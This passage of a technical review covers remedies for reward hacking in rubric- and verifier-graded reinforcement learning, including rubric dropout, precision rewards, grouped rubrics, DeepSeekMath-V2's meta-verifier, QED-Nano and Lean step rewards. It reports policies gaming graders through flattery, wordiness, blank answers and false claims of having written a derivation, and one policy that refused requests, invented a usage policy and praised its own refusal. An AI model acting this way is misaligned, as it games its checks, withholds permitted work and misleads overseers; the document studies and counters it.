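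The damage may also vary a lot between runs. In the paper's main comparison, a GPT-4o-mini grader had to quote supporting text for each criterion. It scored the two methods at 0.815 and 0.829 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, a much smaller gap than the regrading suggests.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and wordiness as known ways to exploit rubric graders. It reproduces reward hacking under controlled conditions by giving the grader known biases, and introduces an automated method for detecting the hacking in a policy's answers.

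### Changing the reward

Other remedies from 2026 still use a rubric but change how it becomes a reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores some criteria at random. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also rewards answers for leaving out false and unnecessary material. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) rewrites the rubric so that related criteria must be met together.

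The table compares each remedy with the standard rubric reward, using a measure that didn't affect training. The figures are on a scale of 0 to 100, but only those within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Training grader | Independent measure | Reference point | Standard reward | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping half the criteria, science | GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Rubric score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5 (peak with standard reward) | 50.4 | 57.4 |
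| Dropping half the criteria, medicine | GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Rubric score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.2 (peak with standard reward) | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Rewarding precision, medicine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | Win rate against the untrained model, judged by GPT-5.4 | 50 (no preference) | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Rewriting rubrics, medicine | Doubao-mini (closed) | Physicians' criteria, graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 (untrained model) | 26.0 | 36.8 |

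Only the precision experiment used an open-weight grader in training. The other results show whether a remedy can work, but not how well it would work with an open-weight grader.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout is meant to keep a policy from relying on a trick by often removing the criterion that the trick exploits. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that their policies failed to exploit a trigger word that worked only half of the time.

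At each training step, Yang and colleagues remove a random share of the criteria. All the answers to a question lose the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. On average, this shrinks every answer's lead by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancels out. The remaining effect is noise, which affects some answers more than others. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by four points on four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first lead either stays at 4 or drops to 0, while the second lands between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. An answer that is better in several ways therefore gets a steadier reward.

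Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. With the standard reward, the largest policy's independent score in science averaged 17.1 points below its peak late in training. Dropout recovered 7.0 of those points, or about two fifths. In medicine, it recovered about two thirds of a much smaller loss. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its own peak by step 600. Each condition had only one run, although dropout generally helped smaller policies too.

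Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes randomly removing criteria less effective. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the results further. A method that gave more weight to the most informative criteria did worse than the standard reward, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

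### Rewarding precision

The standard rubric reward measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The grader divides one unit of credit for each criterion among the sentences that address it, so three sentences with the same advice get a third each and may all count as unnecessary. The reward, called FORK, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

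$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A long answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with 0.6 for each scores 0.6.

With the standard reward, the policy's medical answers became nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. The paper highlights a rise from 10.6% to 68.0%, but the 10.6% is for a stronger baseline that adds new criteria during training. With FORK, the answers were about one and a half times as long as the untrained model's. Recall was 22.6% before training, 35.7% with the standard reward and 32.5% with FORK.

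An open-weight grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, produced this recovery, the largest in the table. Of the five candidate graders, it had the highest average correlation with three closed models (0.71, compared with 0.64 for the closed GPT-4.1 Mini). Its correlation was lower (0.53) for judgements of which sentences were necessary.

The win rate favours FORK because GPT-5.4 judged qualities, such as accuracy and conciseness, that FORK rewards directly. A simpler reward, based on whether the grader judged an answer better overall than the untrained model's, reached a win rate of 65.4% but a recall of only 27.5%. So FORK's main advantage over that reward is that it keeps more of the required content.

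### Grouping and rewriting criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one of them asks for an emergency referral. An answer that leaves out the referral but meets the other nine scores 0.9. If the rubric instead groups the referral with four other criteria and gives credit only when all five are met, the same answer scores 0.5.

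The paper's method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five such groups. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

The independent measure is based on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. After training with the standard reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy met more of the ordinary criteria, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case. ProRubric's policy wrote about half as much and met both.

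Overall, ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, or 38%. Most of this came from no longer scoring each criterion separately. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them raised the score to 34.9, and asking the grader for a single score on the whole list raised it to 36.7. Making the standard policy's answers 42% shorter left the score at 27.1, so their length was not the main problem. Rewriting mattered more in science, where grouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

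The trained policy still scored well below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. Simply training the model to imitate answers from the rubric dataset did much better, at 66.3, although it lowered the model's score on a medical exam.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, applied the physicians' criteria, so no physician judged the answers. The choice of judge can change the conclusion. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the one trained on standard rubric rewards in 1.2% of pairs, while the closed GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90.3%. In medicine, both judges chose the untrained model more often in this comparison, but they gave different results on whether ProRubric's policy was better than the untrained model.

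## Training proof writers with open-weight graders

Although policies have exploited PRMs and rubric graders, some teams have trained better proof writers using a language model's grades as the reward. The two best-documented cases are DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model from a group of university and open-source researchers. Their developers trained both models with GRPO, using open-weight graders. Teams can also avoid an exploitable grader by having the policy write its proofs in Lean, so a program can check every step.

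### A verifier trained on expert scores

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0.

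The verifier reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution, describes any faults it finds, and then gives a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward in training is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that its answer is in the right format.

A weakness of this reward is that it depends only on the score, not on the criticism. Suppose a proof leaves out a small case and the experts gave it 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but blames a correct calculation, gets the full reward, so training would reinforce inventing faults.

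Shao and colleagues countered this with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's criticisms. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses according to whether the faults were real and justified the score, and the team trained the meta-verifier on those grades. Its grade $R_{\text{meta}}$ then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

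In the example, the meta-verifier should give the false criticism a 0, so the verifier earns no reward even though its score is right. The method assumes that checking a stated objection is easier than finding one, as does OSVerify's separate check of each suspected error.

With this reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the increase could come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate. The accuracy of the verifier's proof scores didn't change. Kong and colleagues did find that rewarding correct reasons slightly improved verdicts, but they tested this on only 94 proofs.

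The proof writer's reward for a proof is the verifier's score alone, so better criticisms don't improve that part of the reward unless the scores also become more accurate. They still help by showing the model what to revise, training it to assess its own work, and labelling new proofs.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

When the team asked the proof writer to write a proof and check it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The model writes a proof $Y$, followed by an analysis $Z$ with its own score $s'$, and its reward is

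$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z)\big),$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof. The table shows the highest reward the model can get in each case, which requires full marks from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
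| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model earns more reward for admitting that its proof failed than for claiming it succeeded, and still more for fixing the proof. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, and the verifier can be wrong. If the verifier missed a fatal error in the second row's proof, a model that correctly reports the error loses 0.24.

Self-assessment doesn't seem essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) reused most of this reward design to train Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, but set the weight of the self-assessment term to zero. The model still improved on 133 proof problems, as judged by the closed model GPT-5.5. They didn't compare it with a version trained using the term, so the term could still have helped.

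### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues alternated between training the verifier and training the proof writer. At first, experts labelled the new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
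2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the criticism several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Repeating the analysis helps catch mistakes that the verifier finds only occasionally. But if the verifier never finds a certain kind of mistake, a proof whose only fault is that mistake gets a score of 1. The next verifier then learns to accept the mistake, and the proof writer gets the full reward for making it. gpt-oss-120B's errors clustered in this way when it judged the same Putnam and Hard2Verify solutions repeatedly.

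Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a figure.

### Results from the verifier and from experts

Two of the paper's results rely on its own verifier. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics. Each proof's score was a majority vote over eight of the verifier's analyses. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because, unlike the closed models, it was trained to score well with this verifier or its predecessors.

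In the other result, the model revised its proofs of 31 IMO shortlist problems up to seven times. The verifier's scores rose with more revisions, and the proofs the model rated highest scored well above average. The paper concludes that the model can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones, but a safer conclusion is that the model agrees with the verifier, as it was trained to do.

The expert results are more convincing. For each competition problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds, and could write more than 8,000 proofs per problem. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof.

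| Competition | Problems | Fully solved | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8 |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | 11 | 98.3 |

The proofs of all 20 fully solved problems had passed every check. This is a demanding test of the model's grading, because picking the top-scoring proof from thousands would also pick a flawed proof that the model had scored too highly. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually found the real faults in its own proof.

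DeepSeek's own experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from the paper that introduced IMO-GradingBench. The model beat Google DeepMind's 2025 gold-medal system on the basic half and was competitive on the advanced half. The other systems' scores came from the benchmark's creators.

The experts graded only the proofs selected by a long search, so their marks are weak evidence of the quality of an average proof. The paper also doesn't report expert scores at different points in training, so the verifier's scores could have risen faster than the real quality of the proofs.

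Official graders have since marked a system that used much of the same approach. Moshkov and colleagues entered it in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, only one of which had extra reinforcement learning on writing proofs. The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. Four proofs got full marks and the other two got one point each.

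The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both gave a total of about 32. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference from the official total to a blind spot that the models share. But the difference is small and comes entirely from the two weak proofs, which the models must have given about 4 points out of 14 when the official graders gave 2. The models therefore still scored these proofs as far from complete. The verifier's scale has only one level between worthless and perfect, which may also have made it hard to match a mark of one out of seven.

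### A small model and a rubric for every problem

DeepSeek needed experts and a very large model, but *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used an existing open-weight grader, gpt-oss-20B, with a separate rubric for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. The closed model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics, which award up to seven points for specific parts of a proof and list common mistakes that earn no points.

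One problem defines a sequence by $a_1 = 1$ and $a_{n+1} = d(a_n) + c$, where $d(m)$ is the number of divisors of $m$ and $c$ is a fixed positive whole number. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. The rubric gives one point for a bound such as $d(m) \le m/2 + 1$, four for showing that the sequence can't grow forever, and two for concluding that it repeats. The bound gives $a_{n+1} \le a_n/2 + 1 + c$, so no term exceeds $2c + 2$. Some value must therefore occur twice, and the sequence repeats from there because each term determines the next.

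The rubric gives no credit for arguing from $d(n) < n$ alone. That shows only that $a_{n+1} < a_n + c$, so the sequence could still keep growing. Because the rubric describes this mistake, a weak grader only has to recognise it, which is easier than discovering it.

### Choosing the grader

GRPO compares proofs of the same problem, so Qu and colleagues tested whether a grader could rank and space those proofs correctly. If a grader gives proof $j$ of problem $i$ the score $r_{ij}$, and the average for that problem is $\bar r_i$, the grader's error is the average of

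$$\big|(r_{ij} - \bar r_i) - (r^*_{ij} - \bar r^*_i)\big|,$$

where the starred values come from a trusted grader. Suppose human experts give four proofs 6, 2, 1 and 3. A lenient grader that gives 7, 3, 2 and 4 has an error of 0, because the extra point on every proof makes no difference to GRPO. A grader that marks one of the four about three points too high and is otherwise right has an error of about 1.1.

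For choosing a reward, this measure is better than a score pooled over all problems, because a grader can't do well on it just by telling easy problems from hard ones. However, it doesn't show whether the grader's errors follow a pattern that a policy could learn to exploit.

The team chose a grading prompt for gpt-oss-20B by testing five against human grades on 438 solutions to 22 competition problems. A strict prompt with instructions to follow the rubric closely had the lowest error, 1.21, and the worst prompt had an error of 1.57.

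To choose a grader, Qu and colleagues compared candidate models' grades with those of Gemini 3 Pro, which they had found consistent with human judgement. On solutions to 60 training problems, gpt-oss-20B at medium effort had an error of 1.19, compared with 1.16 for the much larger gpt-oss-120B at the same effort. The team chose the smaller model because it was faster and cheaper. They had already ruled out Qwen3 models of similar size, which couldn't reliably apply all of a rubric's criteria.

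### Results on IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench

The policy, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. It then trained with GRPO on 16 proofs per problem, writing in stages and summarising its progress after each stage. The final system could also use a scaffold, in which the model writes many proofs and combines them over several rounds. The table gives the average grade as a percentage.

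| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| QED-Nano, after reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| QED-Nano with the scaffold | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 43.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 58.7 | 66.7 |

The second and third rows show that reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points but the IMO-ProofBench score by only 0.5, so nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench before the scaffold was added came from imitation. One reason may be that imitation made the model's responses too long. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of them hit the length limit, which made the rewards less informative.

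The training rubrics follow a method from the ProofBench paper, so the policy may have learned to write proofs that suit that style of grading. That can't fully explain its improvement, because its score also rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on IMO-AnswerBench, where only the final answer counts.

On ProofBench, QED-Nano also beat gpt-oss-20B, the model that had graded it, by 6.5 points. With a good rubric, a grader can apparently help train a policy that writes better proofs than the grader does.

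### Who graded QED-Nano

Gemini 3 Pro graded all the proof results in the table, and no gpt-oss model was among the final graders, so the policy wasn't scored by the model it had trained against. But Gemini isn't independent of the reward, since it wrote the training rubrics and supplied the grades used to choose gpt-oss-20B.

Results from different graders also can't be compared directly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 73.8 for DeepSeekMath-V2 on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, with an open-weight DeepSeek model as the grader. In the QED-Nano experiments, where Gemini was the grader, the same model scored 57.9. The two evaluations may also have used different amounts of computation, which could explain part of the gap.

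An experienced member of the QED-Nano team checked a sample of proofs for 14 problems. The evaluator agreed with Gemini's grades on most of them, though Gemini's grades were sometimes too high. The largest disagreement was over a geometry proof for IMO 2025, which Gemini graded 7 and the evaluator graded 0. The proof used the letter $D$ for a point, redefined it as a constant, and later treated $D^2$ as equal to that constant. It also skipped a calculation described as "straightforward (though lengthy)".

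In another case, the model's proof required arctanh to be convex on the whole interval from −1 to 1, but it is not convex for negative numbers. The model calculated the first derivative and presented it as the second. The evaluator gave the proof 0 and noted that the verifier had missed the mistake.

Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence of reward hacking, but their check compared the evaluator's marks with Gemini's, and the policy had trained against gpt-oss-20B. An exploit that worked only on gpt-oss-20B would have raised the training reward without raising Gemini's grade, so this check could easily have missed it. The evaluator also accepted the model judge's verdict on one long coordinate proof because the proof was complex.

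### Lean as a direct step reward

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean instead of a learned grader. Its policies write proofs entirely in Lean, as a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which tactics fail. This avoids a weakness of learned verifiers, which can accept a false step because it sounds convincing.

Kim and Yun convert Lean's report into a score $\varphi$ for each tactic. If the proof passes, every tactic gets 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the first faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The step advantage is $\varphi - \bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the share of proofs in the group that pass. They add this to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the first token of each tactic, because that token usually names the method and so determines what follows.

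In a group of eight proofs where two pass, the advantages are as follows.

| Tactic | GRPO advantage | Step advantage | Total at first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a proof that passes | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

A tactic gets positive credit only if the whole proof passes. Harmless opening steps therefore earn nothing by themselves, unlike in the PRM runs whose outputs collapsed into endless planning or a single sentence.

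In the table, the rewards for good and bad steps in a failed proof also differ by only 0.05. When the penalties were equal, STP-Lean, one of the two policies, did slightly worse on three of four measures and slightly better on the other. The method's advantage may come as much from emphasising the choice of tactic as from locating the error.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter policies and tested them on MiniF2F, which contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet, which contains undergraduate-level problems. The figures are the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts.

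| Reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

The combined reward was at least as good as either part alone in every column. The gains were small, though, and STP-Lean didn't improve on ProofNet. An exact reward prevents the policy from earning credit for invalid proofs, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress.

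Even Lean can reject valid proofs in practice. The team stopped checking any proof that took longer than 15 seconds and counted it as a failure. A 5-second limit gave worse results because even some fairly simple proofs ran out of time.

The main drawback is that the policy has to write formal proofs, and these policies wrote no explanation in ordinary language. LeanPRM avoids this by transferring Lean's labels to prose, but many of the prose steps it labels "incorrect" are correct. Kim and Yun didn't compare their method with a learned PRM, so the experiment doesn't show how much the verdicts' exactness helped.

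### What separates these runs from the failed ones

Several differences could explain why these two proof writers improved while many PRM-trained policies collapsed. Only some apply to both proof writers, and controlled experiments have tested few of them.

| Feature | DeepSeekMath-V2 | QED-Nano | Controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader reasons before its verdict | yes | yes | mixed, and not from proofs |
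| One score for the whole proof | yes | yes | none for prose proofs |
| Human labels | scores and criticisms | choice of prompt only | labels alone didn't prevent collapse |
| The verifier changes during training | yes | no | positive, for small programs |

The best test of whether reasoning before the verdict helps a judge is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores that gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, gave to answers to general instructions. Some judges reasoned first, and others gave only a score. The two kinds differed little on fixed data. When the judges were used to train policies, though, policies trained with score-only judges earned ever higher rewards while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from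 gpt-oss-120b too.

But one of those policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then praise its own refusal. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Reasoning thus brought the training judge closer to the gold standard, but neither was reliable. The reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have acquired its weaknesses.

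Liu and colleagues also gave rubrics to the score-only judges, but this didn't solve the problem. If the same is true of proofs, QED-Nano's rubrics wouldn't have been enough without a grader that reasons. But *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that checkers of final answers were easier to exploit when they reasoned first, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on the task.

The case for whole-proof scores rests mostly on argument, because nobody has trained the same proof writer with the same grader, once with step scores and once with a whole-proof score. PRM-trained policies collapsed into writing blank answers or one correct sentence, because a PRM that checks only for errors finds none in them. Whole-proof grading should score such answers low, since Shao and colleagues' instructions give 0 to a solution that doesn't address the problem, and a blank answer meets none of the requirements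 in QED-Nano's rubrics. But policies can exploit whole-answer grading too, as one trained on rubric scores did when it learned to claim that it had written a derivation.

Human labels can't explain both successes, because the QED-Nano team didn't train gpt-oss-20B on human proof grades. Gadetsky and colleagues' policies collapsed even though the PRM that supplied the reward was trained on human labels. Those labels were for single steps of closed-form solutions, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from expert scores for whole proofs.

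Some experimental evidence supports updating the verifier. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a search kept changing small programs to raise a learned verifier's score. With a fixed verifier, the programs' true reward stalled at 0.178. With a verifier corrected every round against true results, the reward reached 0.297 and was still rising, though an exact verifier led to 0.869. In DeepSeekMath-V2's last two rounds, the verifier and meta-verifier supplied the labels without such outside correction. QED-Nano improved even though its grader never changed.

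The difficulty of the training problems may matter too. The policy in Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run could solve almost none of its training problems. On such problems, GRPO mostly reinforces whichever wrong attempts the verifier overrates. Qu and colleagues removed problems that their starting model never solved, and Moshkov and colleagues kept only problems that their starting model solved in one to three of four attempts. Neither team tested how much this selection protected the policy from reward hacking.
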